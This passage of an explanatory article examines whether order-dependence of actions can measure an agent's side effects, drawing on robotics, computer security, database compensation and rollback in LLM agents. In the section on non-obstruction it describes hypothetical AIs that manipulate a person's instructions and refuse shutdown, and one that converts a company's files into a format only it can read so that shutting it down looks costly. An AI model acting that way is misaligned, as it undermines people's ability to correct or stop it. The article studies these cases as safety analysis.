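which mathematicians call the Lie bracket of f and g. For a robot with heading θ, driving is f = (cos θ, sin θ, 0) and turning is g = (0, 0, 1), where the first two entries are for position and the third is for heading. The bracket is (sin θ, −cos θ, 0), which is movement directly sideways. Because of the square, small manoeuvres are inefficient. Halving the drive to 0.5 m and the turn to 15° reduces the sideways shift from 0.5 m to about 0.13 m, roughly a quarter.

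The Chow–Rashevskii theorem generalises this to systems that stay still when all their controls are at zero and whose controls can run in both directions. *Controllability of driftless systems* (LaValle, 2020) states that such a system can reach every nearby state by small manoeuvres exactly when its controls, their brackets and the brackets of those together cover every dimension. The robot has three dimensions but only two controls, and the bracket supplies the third. Northwestern University's *Controllability of Wheeled Mobile Robots* reaches the same conclusion for a car, provided it has a reverse gear. If the two controls commuted, the bracket would be zero and the robot could never leave a two-dimensional surface in its three-dimensional state space.

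An impact measure that penalised order-dependence would therefore penalise a robot's ability to park. It could also reward damage. If the robot's steering jams, turning has no effect, so it commutes with every other action. The robot has lost most of its options, but its actions no longer depend on order. In any absorbing state, all actions commute because none has any effect, so an order test can warn of such a state only if someone runs it before the agent enters.

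### Other people's options

In most cases so far, one agent has taken both actions. But safety researchers worry more about how an agent affects other people's options than about how it affects its own. An order test can sometimes show whether an agent's action changes what a person's action achieves. In the flight booking, for example, the user's change of date was useful only if it came before the agent read the date.

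An order test treats both parties alike, but the question is whether the agent's act takes options away from the person. Suppose a person edits a document and an agent saves a copy in its own archive. The archived copy depends on the order, so the two acts don't commute, but the person can edit just as well either way. Now suppose an agent turns off a heater that a person was about to turn off. The person's act no longer achieves anything, yet the two acts commute because the heater ends up off in either order.

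Computer security has a one-directional definition called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced to state which users of a computer must not affect which others. (It is unrelated to Wehrle and Helmert's interfering actions.) A group of users G does not interfere with another group G′ if, after any sequence of commands w, every user in G′ sees the same thing as they would have seen if all the commands from G had been deleted from w. Goguen and Meseguer also apply the definition to particular commands. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting a file do not interfere with a certain user, nothing anyone does with those commands can alter what that user reads from the file. If the file didn't exist at the start, the computer will always report to that user that it doesn't exist.

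This check removes the agent's actions, whereas an order test reorders them. It also compares what one person sees rather than the whole state, and covers all sequences of actions rather than one pair. The archiving agent passes even though order matters, because deleting its actions changes nothing for the person editing the document. Two people who can each raise a shared counter fail even though their additions commute, because each can see the other's additions.

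The two ideas are still connected. If an agent's actions commute with a person's at every state, and none of the agent's actions immediately changes what the person sees, then the agent does not interfere with the person. This is because moving all the agent's actions to the end of any sequence does not change the final state. At the end, they don't affect what the person sees, so the person would see the same thing if they were deleted.

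The simplest order test, which compares only final states, also misses differences in what people see. Reading a variable before or after changing it leaves the same final value, but the reader sees a different value. Godefroid and Pirottin therefore require independent operations to return the same outputs and leave the same state in both orders.

Noninterference is much too strict a standard for a helpful agent. SRI, the institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, explains that it rules out any influence on what the other party later sees, and credits it as a foundation for military security policies. Such a strict rule makes sense when the aim is to stop secrets from leaking. But under this definition, an assistant interferes with a person by answering their question, and the definition doesn't distinguish between giving people options and taking them away.

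Alex Turner's 2020 notion of non-obstruction does make that distinction. It is defined over a range of goals that a person might have, assuming the person would act differently depending on the goal. An AI is non-obstructive for those goals if switching it on leaves the person no worse off for any of them than leaving it off would, so help is always allowed.

Non-obstruction can hold when commuting fails, and vice versa. Unlocking a door doesn't obstruct anyone who wants to go through, though unlocking it and walking through are order-dependent. But if an agent breaks a vase, it obstructs a person who wanted to keep it, even if breaking it commutes with everything that person can do. Non-obstruction is also far harder to check, since it requires a list of goals, a prediction of how the person would pursue each one, and a forecast of how things would turn out with and without the AI.

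*Human Control* (2023) turns the idea into a theorem about AI systems that people can shut down. An AI is non-obstructive if letting it continue would remain at least as good as shutting it down when the person's goals and behaviour change. It is obedient if it shuts down whenever the person tells it to. A person is vigilant if they give that instruction whenever letting the AI continue would be worse than stopping it. According to the theorem, as long as the changes in goals and behaviour don't undermine vigilance, an AI is non-obstructive exactly when it is obedient and ensures that the person is vigilant.

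Shutting down at the right times is not enough. The paper considers an AI that manipulates a person's instructions, works out what the person really values, and then disobeys the instructions to shut down when it should. This works well unless the person simply wants the AI to obey, in which case the AI's behaviour has an expected value of −1 for that person, compared with 0 for shutting it down.

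As *Human Control* acknowledges, the comparison with shutdown also leaves a loophole that lets an AI satisfy the definition by making itself indispensable. For example, an assistant could convert all of a company's files into a format that only it can read. Shutting it down would then leave the files unreadable, so letting it continue looks better for almost any goal. Turner's comparison with never having switched the AI on would count that dependence as a loss, unless the assistant's help made up for it. Swapping the order of the conversion and the shutdown would also reveal the problem, because the files stay readable if the shutdown comes first. But shutdown disables everything the assistant can do, so the same test would also flag every useful thing it does.

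## Can an action still be undone after other actions have followed it?

An action can often be undone after others have followed it, but undoing it may spoil what the later actions achieved. Suppose an agent does a, then b, and then undoes a. If a has an inverse, the agent ends up in the state b alone would have produced if and only if a and b commute at the starting state. This is the closest link between order-dependence and reversibility.

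An inverse of a, written a⁻¹, is a fixed undo that a also undoes in turn, so doing the two in either order changes nothing from any state. The proof has one line for each direction:

- If b(a(s)) = a(b(s)), then a⁻¹(b(a(s))) = a⁻¹(a(b(s))) = b(s).
- If a⁻¹(b(a(s))) = b(s), then applying a to both sides gives b(a(s)) = a(b(s)).

In the three-card world, swapping positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again turns ABC into BAC, then BCA, then CBA. If the last swap had undone the first, the result would be ACB, the same as doing only the 2-3 swap. The undo fails because it swaps whichever cards are now in positions 1 and 2, and the 2-3 swap changed the card in position 2.

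In a world with finitely many states, every fixed undo is an inverse. In a world with infinitely many states, it may not be, and then the second line of the proof can fail. One example is a counter that has no upper limit and ignores attempts to go below zero. Raising it, resetting it to zero and then lowering it leaves it at zero, just as the reset alone would. But raising and resetting don't commute, because resetting the counter and then raising it leaves it at one, not zero.

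If several actions follow a, they can be treated as a single b, so a has to commute only with the whole sequence. An undo can therefore stop working and later start working again. For example, doing the 2-3 swap twice after the 1-2 swap returns the cards to BAC, so undoing the 1-2 swap correctly gives ABC.

### What a late undo leaves behind

The group commutator of a and b is the sequence "a, b, undo a, undo b". It returns the agent to its starting state exactly when a and b commute at that state. Otherwise it leaves a residue, which is a net change in state. In the card example, undoing the 2-3 swap takes CBA to CAB, so the residue is a rotation of all three cards. The wheeled robot's sideways shift was also a residue.

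Undoing actions in strict reverse order restores the original state. If the agent undoes b first and then a, each undo starts from exactly the state that its action produced. The agent doesn't need a fixed undo for each action, only one that works from that state. But this also destroys b, which someone may want to keep. For example, a might be an agent's edit and b a colleague's afternoon of work on the same file.

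The agent could instead undo b, undo a, and then redo b, which always gives the result of b alone. Starting from BCA, these steps give BAC, ABC and finally ACB, the same result as swapping positions 1 and 3. So that swap removes a and keeps b, but it isn't the original undo. Finding it this way requires that the agent can undo and repeat b, which is usually true of typing but not of sending an email.

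### Shared documents and patches

This problem arises in shared text editors whenever two people work on one document. Suppose Ana adds an introduction, Ben corrects a word further down, and then Ana presses undo. She expects the introduction to disappear and Ben's correction to stay. Undoing her edit while keeping his later one is called selective undo, and it works if the editor tracks where each piece of text has moved.

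Whether the two edits commute depends on how the editor describes them. "Correct the word on line 25" does not commute with adding lines above it, but "correct this particular word" does. Similarly, if the first action on the cards had been "swap cards A and B, wherever they are", repeating it would have turned BCA into ACB, which is the right answer.

Darcs, a program for tracking changes to code, stores a project's history as a sequence of patches and relies on reordering them. Darcs' *Glossary* gives an example in which one patch adds ten lines at the top of a file and a second changes line 25. If the order is reversed, the second patch has to change line 15. The *Glossary* says that two patches commute if versions of them that are "the same in spirit" have the same combined effect in the other order. This is looser than the usual definition, which requires the actions themselves to stay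 the same when reordered.

To undo an early patch A in the history A, B, darcs first rewrites the history as B′, A′, so that A′ is last. *Request for more details*, a message on the darcs mailing list, describes two ways to undo A′. The user can drop it from the history or record a new patch that inverts its changes. Both produce the same files, but only the second keeps a record of the mistake.

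Sometimes no rewriting can make two patches swap order. A patch that edits a file cannot come before the patch that creates it, so nobody can remove the creation and keep the edit. When two patches don't commute, Darcs treats the later one as dependent on the earlier one. In the terms used for order tests, the first action enabled the second.

Jacobson models the effects of patches as elements of an inverse semigroup, an algebraic structure that suits actions that are possible only in some states. Each element has an inverse, but the inverse has to undo the action only in states where the action was possible. For example, a patch to line six can't be applied to a file with five lines, so there is nothing to undo.

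### Compensating for what others have built on

A database transaction is a group of operations that should take effect completely or not at all. The simplest way to keep a transaction undoable is to lock its data until it finishes, so that no other operation can use the data before then. This works badly if the transaction takes hours.

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long-lived transaction into a saga, a series of smaller transactions that other people's transactions can run between. The database either completes every part or runs compensating transactions to repair the partial result. The compensations run in reverse order, so the saga's own actions are undone in the right sequence. But the database doesn't undo the other people's transactions in between, so it still matters whether the compensations commute with them.

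A compensation may also not be a true inverse. In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace contrast it with a rollback, which leaves no evidence of either the action or its reversal. If a bank sends money back after a mistaken transfer, the account still differs from one that was never involved, even without a fee, because its statement shows both transfers. Shipping the wrong goods requires a return shipment and then another delivery. Whether the compensation counts as an undo depends on whether the state includes the bank statement and the cost of postage.

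In 1990, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz set out a model of compensation that runs from ordinary undo to procedures designed for one application. The theory gives exact conditions for a compensation to be sound. Let T be the transaction to undo, C its compensation, and D the transactions that used T's results. The compensation is sound if T, D and C together end in the same state as some run of D alone from the same start. Three conditions guarantee this:

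1. If C runs immediately after T, it restores the original state.
2. C commutes with D, taken as a whole.
3. No other transaction straddles T or C, so each one runs entirely before or entirely after them.

The proof is the first half of the argument about a and b: C(D(T(s))) = D(C(T(s))) = D(s).

The second condition applies to everything the programs in D do, including any decisions they make, not just their arithmetic. Colombo and Pace describe one transfer that puts 100 euros into an account and another that takes 90 out. Suppose the account starts empty and the bank refuses overdrafts. Cancelling the first transfer after the second leaves the account at −90, but without the first transfer the bank would have refused the second and the balance would be zero. The results differ because checking the balance does not commute with changing it, even though additions and subtractions commute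 with each other.

Requiring the same end state is often too strict, so a weaker version of the theory requires only that the end states stand in a chosen relation. The relation might be that any rule satisfied after D alone is still satisfied after T, D and C. The compensation then has to commute with D only up to that relation. Suppose Ana books seat 12A, Ben takes the next free seat, 12B, and Ana cancels. If Ana had never booked, Ben would be in 12A. The end states differ, but in both Ben has a seat and nobody shares it, which is probably all the airline cares about.

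### The form of the undo

An undo can fail because of its implementation, even when the original actions commute. In an example from *Transactional Information Systems* (Weikum and Vossen, 2002), two transactions deposit money into the same account, and the one that deposited first then aborts. Subtracting its deposit leaves the other intact, but restoring the data page to its contents before the first deposit erases both.

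The second method is to restore a snapshot, which is not a fixed undo. Restoring returns the system to the saved state whatever its current state, so it gives the result of b alone only if b changed nothing. Saving a snapshot is easy and requires no understanding of the action, but restoring it after other actions have followed undoes those actions too.

For longer histories, Weikum and Vossen write out each undo as an explicit step and then simplify. They may swap neighbouring steps that commute, delete an operation and its inverse when the two are adjacent, and delete the reads of transactions that didn't complete. The recovery was correct if this leaves the completed transactions as if they had run one at a time. A late undo is therefore safe if swaps can move it back through the history until it is next to the action it cancels.

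Weihl (1989), in *The Impact of Recovery on Concurrency Control*, showed that the method of recovery also determines which kind of commuting is needed. With update-in-place, operations change the shared data immediately, and the database undoes them if their transaction aborts. With deferred update, each transaction keeps its changes to itself until it commits, and the database simply discards them if it aborts. The two methods use different definitions, both of which treat the answer an operation returns as part of the operation:

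- Two operations commute forward if, whenever each is possible on its own, both are possible in either order and nothing done later could tell the two orders apart.
- An operation q commutes backward past p if, whenever q can happen right after p, it could also have happened right before p, and anything that could follow the actual order could follow the swapped one.

Weihl proved that update-in-place is correct exactly when the database prevents unfinished transactions from overlapping on any pair that fails the backward test. Deferred update is correct exactly when it does so for pairs that fail the forward test. Neither set of forbidden pairs contains the other, as a bank account shows:

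| New operation, while the earlier one is uncommitted | Update-in-place | Deferred update |
|---|---|---|
| successful withdrawal after a successful withdrawal | allowed | must wait |
| successful withdrawal after a deposit | must wait | allowed |
| deposit after a successful withdrawal | allowed | allowed |

With deferred update, two people could each withdraw 7 from a balance of 10, because neither transaction's view of the balance includes the other's withdrawal. With update-in-place, the second withdrawal would fail, but one person could deposit 5 into an empty account and another could withdraw it. Undoing the deposit would then leave a balance of −5. Under the backward test, a deposit can safely follow an uncommitted withdrawal but not the other way round, so whether an action can still be safely undone depends on which action came first.

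### Rollback for AI agents

AI agents that use software tools now face the same problem, and several groups have borrowed these methods from databases. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a team of language-model agents that repairs failures in cloud computing systems. Before each attempted repair, the system records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the failure's severity, a weighted sum of alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. If severity has risen, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

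A repair may make things worse at first. In one illustration, severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, severity rises from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes everything, which brings severity back to 15. STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent asks to delete it. The severity score counts only problems that the monitoring detects, so STRATUS could keep a repair whose side effects raise no alert.

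Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the next best agent. In another benchmark, ITBench, it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. The ITBench result is less impressive than it looks because in eight of the problems STRATUS cleared the injected faults by restarting the failing components, which Chen and colleagues admit may not work on real faults.

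They also tested on AIOpsLab how much the undo itself contributed:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved (of 13) | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| undo, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| retry without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| no retry | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first cleaned up after its last attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but a gap between three and nine is hard to attribute to luck alone.

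STRATUS does not handle undoing after others have acted. A lock lets only one of its agents change the system at a time, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of any way to manage simultaneous changes as a limitation. If a human engineer changed the same setting halfway through a repair, restoring the recorded version would presumably overwrite the engineer's change. Chen and colleagues are also exploring whether a language model could choose to undo only some of the actions on the stack. For this selective undo, the model would have to judge which later actions depend on the ones it removes.

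Other systems also mostly reverse the agent's own steps in order. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which writes a compensating action for each step when it plans a task and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) works backwards through a log rather than leaving recovery to the language model, which might invent a wrong plan. Such a log gives the right order for undoing the agent's own actions, but it doesn't show whether anyone else has since taken actions that depend on them.

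*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a different design, in which an agent that thinks its approach has failed can ask to return to an earlier state. The agent keeps a lesson about what went wrong, which strict reversal would have erased.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents' actions interleave, rolling back one action may require coordination with the other agents. It treats this as a gap in current systems and does not offer a test for when coordination is necessary. A natural test would be whether the actions commute, because an agent whose later actions all commute with the one being undone has nothing to coordinate.

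Another approach is to delay actions so that there is nothing to undo. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes turning an agent's emails into drafts and its messages into a queue that a person reviews in batches. This is deferred update, and Weihl's bank account example suggests where it would go wrong. Two agents sharing a budget of 10 could each queue a purchase of 7, and each purchase would look fine to a reviewer who saw it alone. In a related problem that miclchen points out, an agent may send a follow-up to an email still waiting for approval.

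### How long an undo lasts

All of this assumes that the action can be undone at all. Breaking one of two vases commutes with every other action in that small world, so no later action could prevent it from being undone, but no action can restore the vase. Commuting therefore indicates how long an action stays undoable, not whether it was undoable to begin with. Some learning agents try to estimate from experience whether an action can be undone.

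Agent designers often have to assume that undo will work. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the Planarian system takes snapshots of local data and records a compensating action for each remote change, which works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. *Always-On Agents* distinguishes undoing a stored memory or a half-finished task from undoing an outside effect such as a payment, and finds that undoing outside effects is the rarest. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) mentions a theory that grades every action as idempotent (repeating it changes nothing further), reversible, compensable or irreversible. A single grade doesn't show how soon someone has to act to undo the action.

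Putting a letter in a recycling bin can be undone only until someone empties the bin. The two actions don't commute, because the letter stays in the bin only if the emptying comes first. Likewise, files in the STRATUS backup volume are recoverable only until somebody clears the volume.

Sometimes waiting is enough to make an action irreversible. miclchen notes that Gmail lets users take back an email for 30 seconds, while Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. If a user sends an email and then waits a minute, they can no longer take it back, but if they wait first and then send it, they still can. Other people's actions can also prevent a full undo. Deleting a chat message removes the text, but not what a colleague learned by reading it.

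*NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that a language model operates, proposes that software services report these limits themselves. Each reply would indicate whether the caller can undo the request, how, and by when. If one service calls others, it would pass back the earliest of their deadlines. For example, if a hotel allows cancellation within a day and an airline within an hour, a booking that relies on both could be undone for an hour.

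## What did experiments that reordered a robot's actions find?

In these experiments, the order of a robot's movements mattered mainly when the robot touched something, whether or not the contact changed anything. The main experiments are the 2020 simulations by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, who studied how a robot with no knowledge of its own body could learn what each of its joints does. Their score seems to be the closest anyone has come to an order-based measure of how much an agent affects its surroundings.

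### Philipona's conjecture

Poincaré asked how a mind with access only to its own sensations and movements could form a notion of space. *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018) explains that his answer starts from displacements, which are externally caused changes in sensation that the agent can cancel by moving. For example, if a lamp drifts left, turning the eye left restores the original image, but no movement can restore it if the lamp changes colour.

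In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues turned this into a program that controlled a simulated rat's head through 300 motor signals and received 300 sensor signals, with no information about what any of them meant. The program found six independent ways to move the head as a rigid whole, the right number for three-dimensional space (three for shifting and three for turning). But each was an arbitrary mixture of shifts and turns. Separating them requires knowing which movements commute, since shifts commute with each other and turns about different axes do not. Philipona and colleagues were starting to use the Lie bracket to estimate this.

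In a 2008 thesis, Philipona defined a commutative residue of two actions a and b. It is a further sequence g that makes up for having used the other order, so that "b then a then g" gives the same sensor reading as "a then b". The three-card world had one: an agent that swapped in the wrong order could correct the result by doing the same two swaps again. (In the previous section, "residue" meant the leftover change; here it means the action that removes it.)

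Suppose "b then a" breaks a glass in front of the camera and "a then b" does not. After "b then a", nothing the robot does can restore the image that "a then b" produces, so no residue exists. The 2020 experiments recorded only whether the two orders differed, and searching for a residue would reveal more about reversibility.

Philipona conjectured that actions that don't cause displacements commute with every action. Opening the eyes and moving an arm, for example, should give the same view in either order. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "displacement" for any action that affects the environment, such as moving a limb or driving forward. Poincaré used the word somewhat differently, and turning the head would seem to count under his meaning too, because it can cancel the drift of a lamp. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also prove that action sequences form a group, in which every sequence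 has an inverse. The proof assumes that nothing irreversible can happen, so the theory behind their score doesn't cover the irreversible events that a safety researcher would want to detect.

### A score for each joint

The Sensory Commutativity Probability of a joint is the chance that a random sequence of commands to that joint and a random reordering of it end in the same sensor reading. "Joint" here includes wheels and eyelids. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues estimate it as follows:

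1. Put the robot in a randomly chosen state and draw a sequence of commands for one joint, each between −1 and 1.
2. Run the sequence and save the final camera image.
3. Return the whole simulation to the same starting state, run the commands in a shuffled order, and save the final image again.
4. Measure the distance between the two images, and count the pair as commuting if the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold.

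The score is the share of pairs that commute, so a low score means that order often matters.

When a joint moves freely, its commands add up, so turning 30° left and then 10° right ends in the same place as turning in the reverse order. Order matters only if something interrupts the addition, such as an obstacle or the joint's own end stop, much as zero did for the counter that cannot go lower. This is why it helps to reorder the commands of one joint at a time. Driving and turning don't commute even in an empty car park, so a test that mixed them would respond to ordinary steering. However, testing one joint at a time means the score doesn't measure how two different actions interact, and most of the examples of lost options depend on such interactions.

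The first robot, Polyphemus, lives in a flat simulated room with fixed, movable and moving objects. It has eight joints: a base that drives and turns, a head that turns, two arms with a shoulder and an elbow each, and one eye with an eyelid. It sees a single row of 64 coloured pixels. The simulation has no randomness, so the threshold could be zero, meaning the two images had to match exactly.

The second was a simulation of Fetch, a real robot with two wheels, a torso that moves up and down and a seven-joint arm, in a three-dimensional model of an apartment. In realistic images, a shift of one pixel would count as a difference, so the researchers compared features extracted by VGG16, an image-recognition network. Varying the threshold from 20 to 100 changed the scores but not the ranking of the joints. They then repeated the test with another robot, JackRabbot.

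| Robot | Lowest scores | Higher scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyphemus | base and shoulders | elbows | head rotation and eyelid, both 1 |
| Fetch | wheels | arm joints, rising towards the hand | torso lift, 1 |
| JackRabbot | wheels | arm joints, rising towards the hand | end of the arm |

The main claim of *On the Sensory Commutativity of Action Sequences for Embodied Agents*, a short conference version by Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2021), is that the score is "inversely proportional" to a joint's effect on the environment. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because although the ranking matches what one would expect of shoulders and elbows, they did not independently measure how much each joint changed the room. The scores also depend on the threshold, so a score of 0.7 has no meaning on its own.

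The results are also only a weak test of Philipona's conjecture that opening an eyelid commutes with everything, including moving an arm, because the experiment compared eyelid commands only with each other.

### Why head rotation fooled the other measures

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tried two simpler ways to estimate a joint's effect. The first was to average the change in the camera image after a single command, over 100,000 commands for each joint. By this measure, turning the head has a very large effect because it replaces most of what the robot sees, even though the room stays the same.

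The second was prediction error. They trained a small neural network for each joint to predict the next image, reasoning that joints with large effects would be harder to predict. Head rotation again scored too high, because the network can't predict what lies just outside the robot's field of view. Turning the base was also much harder to predict than driving it forward, although both affect the room about equally.

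An order test avoids this mistake because the head ends up facing the same way after both runs, so the change of view cancels out. This helps when measuring changes to the world through a robot's own camera.

The camera still limits what the test can detect. If an arm knocks over a vase behind the robot, the two final images may be identical. A robot with its camera covered would score 1 on every joint.

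### Boxes, glasses and walls

The researchers also used individual order tests to find objects. They expected the two images to match if the robot moved freely, to differ completely if something immovable blocked it, and to match except in one area if it moved an object.

In *SCOD*, a follow-up study, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2021) give the example of a robot with its arm out and a wall to its right. Turning left and then right brings it back to where it started. If it tries to turn right first, the wall stops it, so the left turn leaves it facing further left than when it started.

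The researchers sorted the outcomes automatically with a neural network trained to mark which parts of two images differ. In the 2020 experiments, it identified the right outcome in 82% of 50 hand-labelled pairs. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from about 69% to 90%. When an object had moved, the overlap between the marked area and the correct area averaged 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. In 20 pairs with unfamiliar rooms and objects, the overlap fell to 0.78, mostly because the network missed a few objects entirely.

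The follow-up did better, with an overlap of 0.97 for moved objects and accuracies of 90.4% for immovable objects and 96.1% for free space. The overlap was 0.84 for unfamiliar rooms and objects. These figures measure how well the network compares images, not whether an order test finds every object a robot disturbs.

An order test can miss a disturbance that has the same result in either order. Suppose a robot's hand moves 10 cm left and 20 cm right, in either order, and a light box stands 5 cm to the right of where the hand starts. Going left first pushes the box to the 10 cm mark, while going right first pushes it to the 20 cm mark, so the test detects the box. If the box were instead a glass that shatters at the first touch, both orders would shatter it, and the test might well detect nothing. If the hand moved 10 cm in each direction, it would touch the glass only when it went right first,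 and the test would detect the breakage. An order test is thus better at detecting objects that a robot pushes than objects it breaks, although breakage matters more for safety.

Walls cause the opposite error. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues put the robot Polyphemus in an empty room, the scores for its base, shoulders and elbows still fell slightly below 1 because it sometimes hit the walls. Adding up to 12 objects lowered the scores, as did lengthening its arms. The score therefore measures contact, whether or not the contact does damage.

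A map of the apartment shows the same thing. For each of many starting positions, the researchers ran ten order tests on the arm joint nearest Fetch's body. At most positions in the cramped kitchen, fewer than 40% of pairs commuted. In the living room and bedroom, mostly between 80% and 100% did, even beside the bed and a low table, because the arm passed above them. An alarm based on this map would go off beside a kitchen cupboard that the robot cannot harm. With only ten tests per position, a spot where one pair in ten differs would still get a perfect score about a third of the time.

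Caselles-Dupré and colleagues considered a simpler test: run one sequence, return the robot to its starting position, and compare the images from before and after. They judged it about as good for finding movable objects but rejected it because it cannot detect walls. The rejected test looks better for finding side effects, where walls should be ignored. It would also reveal the glass that breaks in both orders, and it needs only one run, so the glass doesn't have to be restored.

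### Using the score to learn faster

The last experiment used the scores to speed up reinforcement learning. Polyphemus had to reach a goal worth 50 points in a square room while avoiding three zones that ended the attempt and deducted 20 points. One version of the robot kept only the four joints with the lowest scores (the two base movements and the shoulders). It learned more than twice as fast as a version with all eight joints, averaged over 30 training runs with different random seeds. Another version kept all eight joints but set tighter limits on the size of commands to joints with higher scores. It learned faster than the unrestricted eight-joint version but slower than the four-joint one.

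The researchers did not compare other ways of choosing four joints, so part of the gain may come simply from having fewer joints to control. The task also required only moving around, so the robot didn't need its elbows. The researchers used order-dependence to find the actions worth practising, whereas an impact measure would penalise those actions. Both uses make sense, because joints that contribute a lot to a task can also cause a lot of damage.

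Few later studies have built on this work, and nobody outside the original team appears to have tested the score. In *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences*, Johnstone, Ferret and colleagues (2021) cite it as an early study limited to commuting actions, and extend the idea to any action sequences with the same result. For instance, two 90° left turns are equivalent to two right turns, so an agent that explores at random will face backwards more often than it needs to. Their method uses these equivalences to choose actions that spread the agent more evenly over nearby states, and it improved learning in several environments. But the designer has to supply the equivalences, as the agent does not discover them by reordering its actions.

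### Starting twice from the same state

All the scores come from simulations, where the researchers could reset everything between runs. They also tried the object test on a real Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, using the network they had trained on synthetic images. They report only that the results looked satisfactory.

Besides the broken glass, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues name two obstacles to running the test outside a simulator. Someone has to put every moved object back, and chance events may differ between runs. Chance is easier to handle in principle. A tester can repeat the same order several times to measure how much the results vary, then check whether changing the order makes a larger difference, though this requires even more restarts.

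If a robot tries to put everything back and can't, it has evidence that something it did was irreversible, at least for that robot, and it no longer needs the second run to find out. But it gets this evidence only after the damage is done, such as when a glass is already broken. Some learning agents train a separate reset policy to try to return everything to its starting state.

### Imagining the second run

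If the robot carries out one order and imagines the other with a learned model, as the researchers suggest, the model's errors affect the result. Let x be the real image after the first order, y the image that the second order would have produced, and ŷ the model's prediction of y. The test then measures

x − ŷ = (x − y) + (y − ŷ).

The first term on the right is the effect of order, and the second is the model's error. If the threshold is below the model's usual error, the alarm goes off even when the actions commute. Raising the threshold above that error hides any order effect smaller than the error. The two terms can also cancel. For example, if the real run broke the glass and the model wrongly predicts that the other order would break it too, the test shows no difference.

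It may be better to predict the outcome of both orders, because errors common to the two predictions then cancel. Serval tested this with the two models of the pusher and the T-shaped block. The models typically predicted a difference of about 2.5 pixels in the block's position in the 91 scenes where order made almost no difference, and about 20 pixels in the scenes where it mattered. A threshold between these values would separate the typical cases, even though the models got much of the detail wrong.

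The models may also tell the orders apart by something other than the block's final pose. In a second set of scenes, Serval tested which order the models matched to an image of the final result. Even in the 76 scenes where the block ended in the same pose either way, they chose the correct order 89% and 78% of the time, apparently by relying on the pusher and other traces of the route. When Serval used only the block's predicted pose, accuracy in those scenes fell to chance (50%), as it should. An order test for side effects would likewise need to leave out the robot's own body.

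Some models miss order effects because they don't follow the order they are given. *PAN 2* (2026) tested video simulators on sequences where order matters physically, such as unfolding a stool before reaching for a jar on a high shelf. Scores ranged from 55.3% to 86.0%, and the models often merged or skipped steps. If a model skips the step that differs between two orders, both simulated runs look the same and the test wrongly indicates that order doesn't matter.

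A model also has to be trained on the states that the first action leaves behind. Serval fitted simple predictors to images that had been enlarged or shifted, then used them to predict how the result would depend on the order of these changes. With the image network DINOv2, predictors trained only on the original images scored −0.43, which is worse than predicting no difference. Training them on a mixture of original and already altered images raised the score to 0.65. By the same logic, a model trained without examples of broken glass will probably predict that a glass survives, so its training data has to include real or simulated breakages.

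Hidden influences on the real run are harder to deal with. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat in a current. A model trained on ordinary voyages can predict where boats tend to go on a different heading, but not where this boat would have gone in this current, and the paper proves that more accurate prediction does not solve the problem. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) similarly criticises self-driving car models for ignoring what actually happened after the moment of choice. In an order test, a draught that tips over a vase during the real run would be missing from the imagined one, and the robot would wrongly blame the order of its actions for the broken vase.

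*Counterfactual World Models* proposes correcting the prediction for the other action by adding the difference between the real result and the predicted one. This works well if the effects of the action and the current simply add up, and less well if each changes the effect of the other. Serval points out that the correction can leave an error even when the action and the hidden influence commute exactly, as when one rotates an object and the other enlarges it about the same point.

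Developers can check parts of a model without restarting the real world. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) tests whether a video model returns to its starting view after a movement and its reverse, and whether the view stays still when the agent does nothing. These requirements make sense for a camera that moves through a room without touching anything. But if developers applied them to everything in the picture, the model would have to show a broken glass becoming whole again when the arm that broke it moves back.

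## How do reachability-based impact measures compare with checking order?

Reachability-based measures detect permanent losses that an order test misses, such as a broken vase in a world where all actions commute. They also score each action separately, but they need far more computation. The three best-known are relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks. Each compares what the agent can still achieve with what it could have achieved in a baseline case, and much of the difficulty is in choosing that baseline.

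### Relative reachability

An impact penalty usually changes the agent's reward at each step from r to

r − β d(s, s′).

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, d measures how much the two differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer this penalty to a ban on irreversible actions, which would stop an agent from making an omelette no matter how much someone wanted one. With the penalty, the agent wouldn't walk through a vase to save a little time, but it would break eggs if the reward for the omelette were large enough.

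One simple choice of d is unreachability, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let ρ(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It equals γᴺ if the quickest route takes N steps, and 0 if there is no route. The discount γ is a number such as 0.9, so distant states count as less reachable than near ones. Without discounting (γ = 1), ρ is 1 for every state the agent can reach, however slowly. When actions have uncertain results, ρ is the average of γᴺ under the best policy. Unreachability is then d = 1 − ρ(s, s′).

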